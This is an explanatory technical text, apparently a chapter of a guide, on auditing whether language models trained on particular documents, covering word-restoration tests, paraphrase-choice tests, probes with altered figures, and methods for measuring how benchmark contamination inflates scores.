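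An annual report has few suitable names. Ravichander and colleagues therefore extended the idea to any word that is hard to predict from its context. In one book, for instance, their method picked out the word "hexagon" from a remark that someone is so far from the speaker's inner circle as to be "basically a hexagon". It works as follows:

1. A small language model, BERT, estimates how likely each word is, and the tester selects up to ten of the least likely.
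2. Optionally, other small models try to guess the selected words, and the tester drops the ones they get right.
3. The tester hides the remaining words one at a time and asks the audited model to restore each.
4. In the tests on fiction, a passage counts as memorized if the model restores at least two words.

The second step is a crude guessing baseline for individual words. The small models limit its accuracy, because a large model can infer words that they cannot.

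Ravichander and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 passages, about half from popular older books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. In the table, precision is the share of flagged passages that came from the older books, and recall is the share of passages from the older books that the test flagged.

| Test | GPT-3.5: precision | GPT-3.5: recall | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall |
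|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring characters' names | 83% | 47% | 82% | 75% |
| Restoring improbable words | 76% | 12% | 82% | 62% |
| Continuing the passage | 53% | 70% | 57% | 64% |

With equal numbers of old and new passages, a precision of 82% means that a positive result raises the odds of membership by a factor of about 4.6. For continuation, the factor is only 1.3. Exact matches are still strong evidence, because the researchers scored continuations by how many words they shared with the original in the same order, and ordinary prose shares many words by chance.

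These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the two groups differ in age and fame. A model could also learn a character's name from reviews or summaries without being trained on the novel. The method did worse on news. It flagged about 68 of 200 articles for GPT-4, and 44 of these were among the 100 from the *New York Times* lawsuit. The other flagged articles were from CNN and were published after the model's training data ended.

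A further experiment avoids the problem by using the same text before and after training. GPT-3.5 restored 17% of the improbable words in a set of expert-written science questions before Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned it on those questions, and 90% afterwards. With the optional filter, which cut the number of words from 448 to 258, the figures were 7% and 85%. The filter removed most of the words that the model could restore before fine-tuning, but also many that it could not. As in other fine-tuning experiments, the results probably overstate how well the method would work on pretraining data.

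### Picking the original from paraphrases

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) turns the task into a multiple-choice question. The tester shows the model a passage from a document and three paraphrases written by a language model, and the model has to pick the original. Since models tend to favor certain answer positions, the tester repeats the question with the options in all 24 possible orders. A book's score is the share of correct answers over all its passages, about 34 per book in the study. The tester compares this score with those of books too new for the model to have seen.

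Duarte and colleagues tested DE-COP on 165 books, published either before 2022 or from 2023 on. Across five models, its scores separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.92, which they report as a 9.6% improvement over Min-K%'s average of 0.84. But another simple score in the comparison, based on how a text's perplexity changes when it is lowercased, averaged 0.90. On scientific papers, which developers commonly include in training data, DE-COP's AUC was 0.91 for Claude 2.1 but only 0.73 for Llama 2 70B. The older books were mostly bestsellers, and Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that online quotations and discussions may have made them easier to recognize. Annual reports are unlikely to be quoted or discussed online as much.

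The study also tested completion and a modified name cloze on the older books. Given a 50-token prefix, ChatGPT completed 0.8% of passages and Claude 2.1 completed 3.6%, even though a rough match was enough. In the cloze test, they filled in 31% and 39% of the missing words, respectively. They picked out the original passage from four options 72% and 73% of the time, but these scores are less impressive than they look beside the others because random guessing would give 25%.

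### Style cues in the paraphrases

A model can also pick the original because the paraphrases look machine-written. If the port's report uses the phrase "box traffic firmed" and all three paraphrases use some version of "container volumes increased significantly", the original is easy to spot. Zhao and colleagues' text-only classifier could tell GPT-4's paraphrases from originals almost perfectly. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) evaluated the same kinds of scores for detecting training data and for detecting machine-written text, so it is hard to be sure whether a model is responding to text it was trained on or to signs of machine writing.

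Szczecina, Gaffori and Li (2025), in *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models*, found error messages and half-finished sentences among DE-COP's published paraphrases. Some paraphrases were only 20% as long as the original, and others were 250% as long. Each flawed option that a model can rule out raises its chance of guessing the original.

Duarte and colleagues gave the test to ten people, who averaged 34%, not far above chance. Unlike the models, they did better on the new books than on the old ones, which makes it less likely that the old books were simply easier. But the sample was small, some participants were not native English speakers, and a language model may notice cues that people miss.

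The results also depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. Claude 2.1 separated old books from new with an AUC of 0.95 when Claude 2.0 wrote them, and 0.88 when ChatGPT did. Duarte and colleagues suspect that a model is slightly better at recognizing its own writing. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, which used DE-COP on OpenAI's models, avoided this by having Claude write the paraphrases.

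Comparing the suspect documents with controls largely removes the effect of cues that are equally strong in both, because those cues raise both scores. Suppose a model identifies the original wording of 60% of paragraphs from the port's published reports and 45% of paragraphs from unpublished ones. The correction for guessing then estimates that the model recognized (60 − 45) / (100 − 45), or 27%, of the published paragraphs from training. This works only if the same model paraphrased both sets and the reports are similar in style. An old report in formal prose could stand out from modern paraphrases more than a new one does.

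DE-COP needs many passages from each document. Ravichander and colleagues applied it to 600 single passages with GPT-3.5, where it had a precision of 58% and a recall of 63%. Just over half the passages came from the older books, so a positive result multiplied the odds of membership by only about 1.3. Restoring names had a precision of 85% and a recall of 48% on the same passages. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* reports that comparing many sampled continuations with the original matched or beat DE-COP on every data set, at lower cost and without a second model to write paraphrases. DE-COP also failed to detect fine-tuning data that most other tests detected easily.

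### Sampling one word at a time

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) proposed SimMIA, which estimates a membership score from text output alone. Earlier methods sampled long continuations, which soon drift away from the original. SimMIA gives the model the true text up to each word and samples only the next word, up to 100 times. It scores the samples by how close they are in meaning to the true word, so "harbor" gets partial credit when the true word is "port". It then repeats the process with unrelated, unseen text before the true text and compares the two scores. This comparison is a text-only version of ReCaLL, which did worse than chance on OLMo-Detect.

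SimMIA had an average AUC of 0.70 on Duan and colleagues' matched collection with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. SaMIA, an earlier text-only method, had 0.55, and the plain loss, which needs token probabilities, had 0.74. All three figures probably overestimate performance on ordinary documents, because Yi and Li used the version of the collection with the strictest limit on overlap. The loss had an AUC of 0.78 on biomedical papers in that version, whereas *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* reports 0.53 for a Pythia model of the same size in a version with a looser limit.

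Yi and Li also tested SimMIA on commercial models, and its AUC was 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.76 for GPT-5. But the members were Wikipedia texts about events in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members were about events in 2025. Because of this gap in dates, as on WikiMIA, we can't conclude from these results that SimMIA detects training data in these systems. Even on this easy collection, a high AUC did not guarantee that SimMIA could classify single texts reliably. Its AUC for Pythia was 0.85, but it caught only 9% of members at a false positive rate of 5%.

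The method also requires many samples: about 1.5 million for a 7,500-word report, at 100 per word with the added text and 100 without it. Yi and Li cut the number to ten per word for the commercial models and used texts of only 32 words. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (September 2026) also uses estimated word probabilities.

### Reworded training data

All these tests work only if the model trained on something close to the original wording. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original texts, and the membership signals it measured fell sharply. Completion and gap-filling should suffer at least as much, because they require the exact words. If a developer had another model rewrite the port's report before training, the developer's model might know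 that the port handled 418,260 containers and still fail every test of the report's wording. To detect that knowledge, the authority would have to ask about the figure itself.

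## Testing specific facts with altered figures

A perturbed-figure probe tests whether the model knows a figure, regardless of the wording it trained on. The port authority can take a sentence from the report, replace its figure with equally plausible false ones, and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true figure than to the false ones.

Exact numbers suit such a test because they are hard to guess and easy to alter. Changing a few digits leaves the rest of the sentence the same, so the original can't be identified by its style, as it sometimes can when a language model writes the false options. Numerical answers are also easy to grade by checking whether they match the report.

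The closest published method is FACTOR, from *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023). It turns a corpus into true statements with false variations and compares the probabilities a model gives them. It measures how prone a model is to state facts, wherever the model learned them. The probe described here alters only figures and adds matched decoys and controls. Other researchers have tested several of these parts separately, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on models whose exposure to the documents is known. Its real error rates are therefore unknown, and the calculations below show only how it would behave if its assumptions held.

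### Building the probe

1. List the report's figures and discard those that a model could get without the report.
2. Make nine decoys for each remaining figure.
3. Put each of the ten numbers into the sentence and record the probability the model gives to the number's tokens.
4. Also show the model all ten versions and ask it to choose, rotating their order.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with reworded sentences.
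6. Run the same procedure on control documents and, if possible, on a model that never saw the report.

The first step rules out the container total, 418,260, because a newspaper printed it and the four quarterly totals add up to it. A better candidate would be the statement that the authority removed 286,140 cubic meters of silt from the east basin, if a search finds that number nowhere else. The auditor also has to check the report itself. If it gives the cost of the dredging and the price per cubic meter, a model that learned those two figures could calculate the volume.

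The nine decoys for the silt figure might be 245,630, 251,870, 257,340, 263,910, 268,450, 274,720, 280,390, 291,560 and 297,280. Like the true figure, they all have six digits, start with 2 and end in a single zero. The true figure is the eighth smallest of the ten, and the auditor should randomize this position for each figure. Decoys made by moving each true figure up and down by equal amounts would always leave it in the middle, and a model could do well by choosing the middle value. The decoys also have to be false, so if the authority first published 280,390 as a provisional figure, the auditor should replace that decoy.

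To score a version, the auditor gives the model the sentence up to the number and adds the log-probabilities of the number's tokens. Suppose the model gives "286" a probability of 0.03, the comma 0.98 and "140" 0.02, for a sum of −7.4. For the decoy 280,390, the probabilities might be 0.04, 0.98 and 0.001, for a sum of −10.1. The true figure, 286,140, scores higher, although the model would produce it less than once in a thousand attempts. The ten versions should have the same number of tokens, because each extra token tends to lower the sum.

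An auditor with black-box access has to rely on the forced choice. Each figure takes ten queries, rotating the ten versions so that each appears once in every position, so 60 figures take 600 queries per wording. The true figure ranks first if the model picks it most often. The forced choice helps the model more than the probability score does, because the model can compare the numbers and look for the odd one out.

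Rewording separates knowledge from memorization. If the model has only memorized the report's text, the true figure may score higher than the altered ones in the report's own sentence but not in a rewording such as "Dredging of the east basin produced 286,140 cubic meters of silt". Several wordings of one fact are not independent evidence, so the auditor should average their scores and count each figure once.

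### Sixty figures against chance

A model that knows nothing about the report should put the true figure first in one case out of ten. With 60 figures, that makes six first places on average. Suppose the audited model manages 15. If the figures are independent, the probability of 15 or more by chance is

P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(60, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁶⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 15 to 60, ≈ 0.00067

or about 1 in 1,500. Here C(60, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 60 figures come first. Eleven first places would already be enough for a p-value below 0.05.

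The probe can miss a small amount of knowledge. If a model has learned each figure with a probability of 10% and guesses the rest, it ranks the true figure first 19% of the time, and its chance of ranking at least 11 of the 60 true figures first is only about 60%. The auditor can get more information from the same data by using the full ranking. A model that only guesses gives the true figure an average rank of 5.5, and its average over 60 figures falls below about 4.9 only about 5% of the time. For one figure with nine decoys, Gekhman and colleagues' measure of knowledge is (10 − rank) / 9.

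Figures from the same annual report are unlikely to be independent test items. Twelve monthly figures from one table are closer to one observation than to twelve, because a model that has learned the table may know them all, and a model that hasn't may misjudge them all in the same direction. Taking one figure from each of many tables is better.

### When the true figures look more natural

The 1 in 1,500 also assumes that an ignorant model has no reason to prefer the true figure, which can fail even when the decoys look well matched. One known cause is the distribution of first digits. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers in many real collections that start with the digit *d* is

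P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found this skew in a public body of training text and traced a bias in the digits that models generate to it. If an auditor made decoys by replacing all the digits at random, only one in nine would start with 1, and a model with this bias would prefer the true figures without having learned any. Keeping the first digit fixed removes that cue. Others are harder to anticipate, such as a budget that is usually a round number or a trend that continues from earlier years.

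Suppose such cues let a model that hasn't learned the figures rank the true one first 20% of the time. It would then average 12 first places out of 60 and have a 21% chance of getting 15 or more, so a score of 15 would no longer be strong evidence that a model knows the figures. Correcting that score for guessing gives an estimate of 17% known figures with a baseline of 10%, but only 6% with a baseline of 20%.

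Running the same items on an unexposed model corrects for this, because both models see the same cues. Suppose the unexposed model ranks 12 true figures first, including 7 that the audited model also ranked first. Then only the audited model succeeded on 8 figures, and only the unexposed model succeeded on 5. If exposure made no difference, each of these 13 figures would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as favorable to the audited model as 8 to 5 would occur 29% of the time. If the unexposed model had ranked only 6 first, 3 of them shared, the split would be 12 to 3 and the probability 1.8%. This is still much weaker evidence than 1 in 1,500, because the unexposed model's score is also subject to chance.

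The comparison should use ranks, not raw probabilities. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) computed five membership scores for 42,800 prompts about company shares on seven models with different training cutoffs, then tested whether the scores could show which models had a given date in their training data. The AUC of the raw scores was as high as 0.99, but it fell to between 0.49 and 0.54 after the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale. The raw AUC had been high mostly because some models give higher scores to everything. Ranking the ten versions within each model avoids this error, but it does not remove differences in guessing ability between the models. Control documents can reveal those differences.

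### Knowing part of a figure

A model may know a figure's approximate size without knowing its exact value. If a newsletter reported that the authority had removed "about 286,000 cubic meters" of silt, a model that learned this would rank 286,140 above all nine decoys listed earlier. The probe would count the figure as known, although the model knows only its first three digits and learned them from the newsletter, not the report.

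The auditor can detect this with a second set of decoys that share those digits with the true figure, such as 286,310, 286,470 and 286,720. The model in the newsletter example should rank the true figure first among the distant decoys but do no better than chance among the near ones. With token probabilities, the auditor can compare "140" directly with other endings after "286,". Success on the near decoys is better evidence that the model learned from the report or a close copy, because secondary sources tend to round.

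Language models often have only partial knowledge of economic statistics. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s and averaged ten answers for each. For the 2010s, the root-mean-square error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for economic growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. The model followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. It might do well on all four series in a probe with decoys far from the true figures, but with closer decoys it would probably do better on unemployment and inflation than on the two growth series.

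The model also blended different versions of the same figure. Statistical offices revise growth figures for years after the first estimate. When Crane and colleagues asked for the fully revised figure, the answers best matched a weighted average of published figures that put 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first estimate. An auditor who tests a revised figure against decoys near the first estimate could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing about the revised figure. The model also knew the newest figures less well. Errors for most series roughly doubled in the period leading up to its knowledge cutoff of April 2024, possibly because less had been written about those months. For the same reason, a model may learn little about a port report published just before its cutoff.

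### Recall of economic and market figures

The simplest test is to ask the model for the number without offering decoys. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for statistics and share prices from 1990 to early 2025, covering dates before and after its October 2023 cutoff. The table gives the average size of the model's errors.

| Figure requested | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
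|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| US economic growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| The same, given the two previous closes | 0.50% | 0.64% |

The model's answers for dates after the cutoff give only a rough baseline for guessing, because there are just 6 observations for economic growth and 17 for unemployment and inflation. Some of its answers for earlier dates are too accurate to be guesses. For the monthly change in US payroll employment, which fluctuates widely, its average error was 0.00% over the 108 months to September 2023 and 97% afterwards.

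The last row shows why the probe excludes figures that a model can derive. When the question gave the two previous closes, GPT-4o came within 0.64% of index values from after its training cutoff, because share indexes seldom move far in a day. Its small error on values from before the cutoff is therefore not evidence that it memorized them. The direction of the change is more informative, because GPT-4o got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after, given the two previous closes in both cases.

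Recall also depended on how much people had written about a company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues divided companies into five groups by market value and asked for month-end share prices. Over roughly the ten years before the cutoff, the average error was 3.2% for the largest companies and 15.2% for the smallest. A port's dredging figures are more obscure than almost any share price, so a model could have trained on the report and still fail to recall any of them. Errors for Apple and Microsoft were surprisingly large over their full histories, at 36% and 27%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older data is diluted in the training text. Share splits may also have contributed, because they leave two prices for the same day, the original and one adjusted for the split. An auditor should check whether a figure has more than one published version before marking an answer wrong.

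Refusals were also poor evidence that a model didn't know a fact. In another experiment, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for economic growth in later quarters. When the instruction appeared in both the question and the system message, which sets the model's general behavior, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters. When it appeared only in the system message, the model answered for 50 of the 51, with an average error of 0.05 points. They conclude that any such test gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored.

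None of these results identifies a source, because figures such as the closing value of the S&P 500 appear on countless web pages.

### Asking with only a name and a date

Researchers who test whether language models can predict share prices worry that a model may remember what happened next, which they call lookahead bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure this with a question that contains almost no information. It names a company and a date and asks whether the share price closed up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. From the probabilities of the first token of the answer they compute

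LAP = P(up) + P(down)

where LAP stands for lookahead propensity. It is close to 1 if the model commits to a direction and close to 0 if it says it doesn't know. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

Gao and colleagues asked such questions for 91,357 combinations of company and day from 2012 to 2023. LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases, and in about 42% the model put nearly all its probability on "unknown". In 7,806 cases from 2024, after the model's training data ended, LAP never reached 0.0001. The model committed to an answer far less often on a similar question about companies' investment spending, where LAP was below 0.2 for 96% of company quarters even before the cutoff.

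The sharp drop after the cutoff may have two causes. The model has no memory of 2024, and it may also recognize 2024 as a year about which it should say "unknown". LAP also measures commitment to an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. To check correctness, Gao and colleagues used P(up) − P(down) to predict the actual returns. The relationship was statistically clear but weak. An increase of one standard deviation in this difference went with a return 0.127 percentage points higher, about 3% of a standard deviation of returns. The relationship should have been much stronger if the model had remembered the direction whenever it committed to one, so many of its confident answers were probably guesses.

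Gao and colleagues also tested whether memory improved the model's forecasts from news headlines. A one-step improvement in the model's rating of the news, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.14 points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1. The difference was not significant in 2024, as the memory explanation predicts. But LAP hardly varied that year, so the 2024 result is weak evidence either way.

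The port authority could ask the model in the same way whether the amount of silt removed from the east basin rose or fell in a given year. It could use high LAP to identify which questions the model will answer, but it would still have to grade the answers and compare them with a baseline.

### Quizzing a model on a text

*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts to test whether a single text was in a model's training data. GPT-4 wrote four multiple-choice questions about each text, and the attack classified the text as training data if the tested model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC was 0.873 across six models and four data sets. Three earlier attacks, run only on the four open models, averaged 0.667.

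These figures come from favorable conditions. Chen and colleagues collected texts from after the models' cutoffs, split each data set in half and fine-tuned the models on one half. This split largely avoids the distribution shift that spoils many membership tests. But they trained three of the four open models for 100 passes through the data and the fourth for 200, whereas a report in pretraining data may appear once.

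The rule for calling a text a member is also lenient. With four options per question, a model that picks at random answers at least two of four questions correctly 26% of the time. If it has a 40% chance of guessing each answer, the false positive rate rises to 52%. One published question asks for the viewer rating of the television series *Nobody Wants This* and offers 3.1, 6.1, 8.1 and 0. Anyone who knows that popular series rarely score as low as 3.1 can rule out half the options. Decoys therefore need to match the true figure in plausibility as well as in form.

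Questions about numbers worked less well than questions about text. On film and television records, with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.755 for purely numerical questions, 0.880 for purely textual ones and 0.820 for a mixture. Numbers of up to four digits were easier to detect than longer ones. This creates a trade-off for the port authority, because the long numbers that are hardest to guess may also be the hardest for a model to learn. Simple questions had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for elaborate ones, so the sentences in a figure probe should probably be short and direct.

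### Models that overlook false figures

Giving the model a sentence with a wrong figure and seeing whether it objects would be an unreliable substitute for using decoys, as Aarnes and Setty (2025) show in *NumPert*. They altered the numbers in true claims from fact-checking sites to make them false, then gave language models the claims with the evidence needed to check them and asked for a verdict. The models did not have to remember the correct figure, since it was in the evidence.

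Accuracy fell by up to 62 percentage points for the leading commercial models. The worst results came from alterations that a figure probe would not use, such as replacing the digits with "#" signs or putting a minus sign before a percentage. The models often filled in the hidden number from the evidence or dismissed the minus sign as a typo. When Aarnes and Setty replaced numbers with random ones of the same length, the models in the main comparison caught 79–97% of the false claims without being shown any examples. When Aarnes and Setty raised the numbers by 10% and wrote them out in words, the models caught 56–86%. A 10% change is closer in size to a good decoy, although writing the numbers as words may account for some of the misses.

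Models accepted some altered claims because they tolerated small differences. One model detected the difference between $330,000 in a claim and $300,000 in the evidence but treated it as a minor discrepancy. After seeing examples of altered claims, it rejected the claim because of the same difference. So a chatbot may have learned how much silt the port removed even if it accepts a sentence with the altered figure of 291,560 cubic meters.

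A model's objection to a false figure is also weak evidence that it knows the true one. The same models, again without examples, accepted only 72–87% of the original true claims, even with the evidence available. A model that rejects many statements of every kind will reject most false figures whether or not it knows the true ones. If the authority has to use yes-or-no questions, it should ask about the true figure and the decoys separately and compare how often the model accepts each. The forced choice is a better design because the model has to pick one of the ten figures, so a general tendency to agree or object can't affect the result.

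## Measuring how much benchmark contamination changes a score

CoDeC and dataset inference try to establish whether a model trained on a benchmark. A buyer who compares models by their benchmark scores also needs to know whether that training raised the score. The effect of contamination is

effect = the model's score − the score it would have got without exposure

If a model scores 80% and would have scored 72% without seeing the benchmark, contamination raised the score by 8 points. Researchers can't observe the second score for a finished model, so they estimate it from similar questions that the model has not seen. This second score resembles the guessing baseline, but it also includes everything the model can work out by skill.

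### Newly written questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes an early comparison that used 1,205 new problems, written by people in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. The new set, GSM1k, matched GSM8K in the estimated number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

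Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models with larger drops also tended to assign GSM8K's text a higher probability, which suggests that memorization caused part of the drop. But these models had done more than memorize answers, since Phi-2, whose accuracy dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

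The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models reasoned well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones, or that their developers had been more careful about contamination. They lean toward the first explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral kept the benchmark out of that model's data alone. Having seen the problems can't raise the score of a model that can solve them all anyway, so the lack of a drop is not evidence that the benchmark was missing from the training data. The best models scored above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, which leaves little room for contamination to raise the score.

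### Altered questions

Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's accuracy on the original wording of a question and on a paraphrase. Because both scores come from the same model, the comparison separates exposure to the questions from the greater ability of newer models.

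A model's score can drop on altered questions for reasons other than contamination. If an auditor changes "12 boxes of 4 pens" to "17 boxes of 23 pens", the arithmetic becomes harder. Brittle reasoning, which is a real weakness, can also lower the score. A model may have learned a method from thousands of similar problems that works only when a problem has the usual form. It would then fail on an unusual rewording even if it had never seen the original question.

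Testing models that have not seen the benchmark can show how much harder the altered questions are. Suppose a suspect model's score falls from 80% to 68% and the unexposed models' average falls from 70% to 63%. The estimated effect of contamination is 12 − 7, or 5 percentage points. Subtracting the unexposed models' drop corrects for the difference in difficulty if it affects all the models equally, but not for brittleness specific to the suspect model.

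Another approach compares questions within the original benchmark. *Excess Separability* proposes ranking the questions by how strongly the model's activations suggest exposure, then subtracting the model's accuracy on the bottom quarter from its accuracy on the top quarter. Easy questions may look more familiar because they are short and common online, so the method also matches the two groups by how many unexposed models answer each question correctly.

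### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, made the comparison into a statistical test. It uses a group of reference models to predict the suspect model's score on the original benchmark from its score on a second one:

δ = score on the original − H(score on the second benchmark)

The function H finds where the model ranks among the reference models on the second benchmark and returns the score at the same rank on the original. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points. Repeating the calculation with resampled questions and reference models gives a p-value.

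What δ measures depends on the second benchmark. If the second benchmark is a reworded copy of the original, δ measures how much the score depends on the exact wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, δ measures the model's advantage on the original questions, even if that advantage survives rewording. If it is a different benchmark for the same skill, δ measures any advantage that doesn't carry over to it, which may not come from exposure.

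To validate the test, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models on half of a benchmark's questions, using the original wording for 46 models and paraphrases for the rest. The comparison with reworded questions detected contamination in 89% of the 46 models, and the comparison with new questions detected it in 98% of all 61. The estimated effects closely followed the true ones, which they measured as the gap in score between the trained and untrained halves.

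Among models of the time, the comparison with new questions gave an effect of 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 7 points for Llama 3 70B on a science benchmark. The comparison with a different benchmark was harder to interpret. It gave Phi-2 a 36-point advantage on GSM8K, but GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning, while the other benchmark required it to choose an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference in format caused the gap.

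ConStat also defines contamination as an advantage on a benchmark that does not carry over to similar questions, whether or not the model was trained on the benchmark questions. A developer who trains many models and publishes the one with the best benchmark score can produce such an advantage without training on the questions. A positive result therefore does not prove that the model saw the questions. The test can also miss an effect that the reference models share, because it only compares the suspect model with them.

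### Questions from after the training cutoff

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming contest problems with their release dates, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training ended. GPT-4o's score fell on problems released from November 2023, its official cutoff, and a DeepSeek model's score fell on problems released after August 2023. The drop was mainly on problems from the website LeetCode, while scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, stayed fairly steady.

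An earlier study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), also considered how widely people had shared each problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only on those published before the cutoff. If popular problems were just easier, the relationship should also have appeared for problems published after the cutoff.

Later contests can be harder, which lowers scores even without contamination. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for this with control models whose training ended after the last problem in the comparison. The controls could have seen problems from both periods, so a drop in their scores should reflect difficulty. DeepSeek-V3-0324's score dropped 5.1 points more than the controls' scores did (95% interval −1.3 to 11.5). The excess was larger around April and May 2024 than at the model's cutoff in July,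 and the study does not count it as a detection.

A model may have already seen some of the content in a recent document. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 software projects created in late 2023, around or after the reported cutoffs of three models. For each model, between 68 and 82 of the projects showed signs of memorization with a p-value below 0.05. Chance could account for up to 29 of these, but new projects also reuse older code and documentation, which the models may have seen.

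Rewording dated questions can remove the drop in scores after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to reword 400 *LiveCodeBench* problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the original problems published after their cutoffs, but they showed no clear drop on the reworded ones. An auditor who tests only reworded questions could therefore miss an effect that the original wording would reveal.

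### An experiment with answers that cannot be derived

All these methods use other questions or other models to infer what a model would have scored without contamination. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) instead controlled exposure and measured performance on the same questions with and without it.

The experiment, from September 2026, used 2,048 families of tasks, half database queries in SQL and half short Python programs. Each task gives the model an arbitrary code and four possible values for one part of the program. Only a private registry links the code to the correct value, so a model that has not seen the registry entry has to guess. To make sure that the choice of value mattered, Singh ran the program with each value on hidden test data. He kept a task only if the correct value always gave the right output and each of the others failed at least a quarter of the tests.

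He then divided the tasks into two balanced halves and trained two adapters for each combination of model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Adapter A trained on the registry entries for one half and adapter B on those for the other, and both also trained on the same kinds of unrelated material. Both adapters answered every task, so each task had one score from the adapter trained on its entry and one from the adapter that wasn't. Easier questions and the general effects of extra training therefore can't explain the difference between the two scores.

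| Model and task | Accuracy, unexposed | Accuracy, exposed | Gain, original task | Gain, paraphrased | Gain, renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Unexposed accuracy was almost exactly the 25% expected by chance. All 12 gains were positive, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. For the last column, Singh renamed the database's tables and columns or the data fields that the Python program used.

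The gains evidently did not depend on the exact wording of the task. But the paraphrased and renamed versions kept the arbitrary code and the correct value, so a model could still use the code to recall the answer. Similarly, a model can recall the answer to a rephrased question about the port, because the port's name and the year still identify the fact.

The size of the gains is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary contamination. The training data contained 64 examples of each fact, 32 in each of two formats, and fewer repetitions might have produced smaller gains. Even with this much repetition, the exposed adapters gave wrong answers 64–72% of the time. Corrected for guessing, the gains are equivalent to knowing 4–14% of the answers. Singh also ran the adapters at only 28–44% of full strength, and a stronger setting might have produced larger gains. He trained only one adapter for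 each half, so the intervals do not show how much the results would vary if he repeated the training.

### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH is a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as low as uncontaminated ones. At about 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

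The loss on the benchmark's text fell with far fewer copies. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated was possible with unlimited training on the uncontaminated data. Training on a benchmark can therefore measurably lower the loss on its text without raising the score.

The high scores came from memorized solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04%, no matter how many copies the model had seen. This differs from Singh's result, partly because his model had to recall one value from a code that stayed the same, while these small models had to write out a solution and could not do the mathematics without their memorized text.

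Sampling more randomly also exposed the memorization. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. With 1,000 copies in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40. With ten copies or fewer, it only halved the already low score. Accuracy also fell as solutions got longer. Testing a model at two temperatures could therefore help reveal a memorized solution, but the model might still give a short memorized answer, such as a container total, at the higher temperature.

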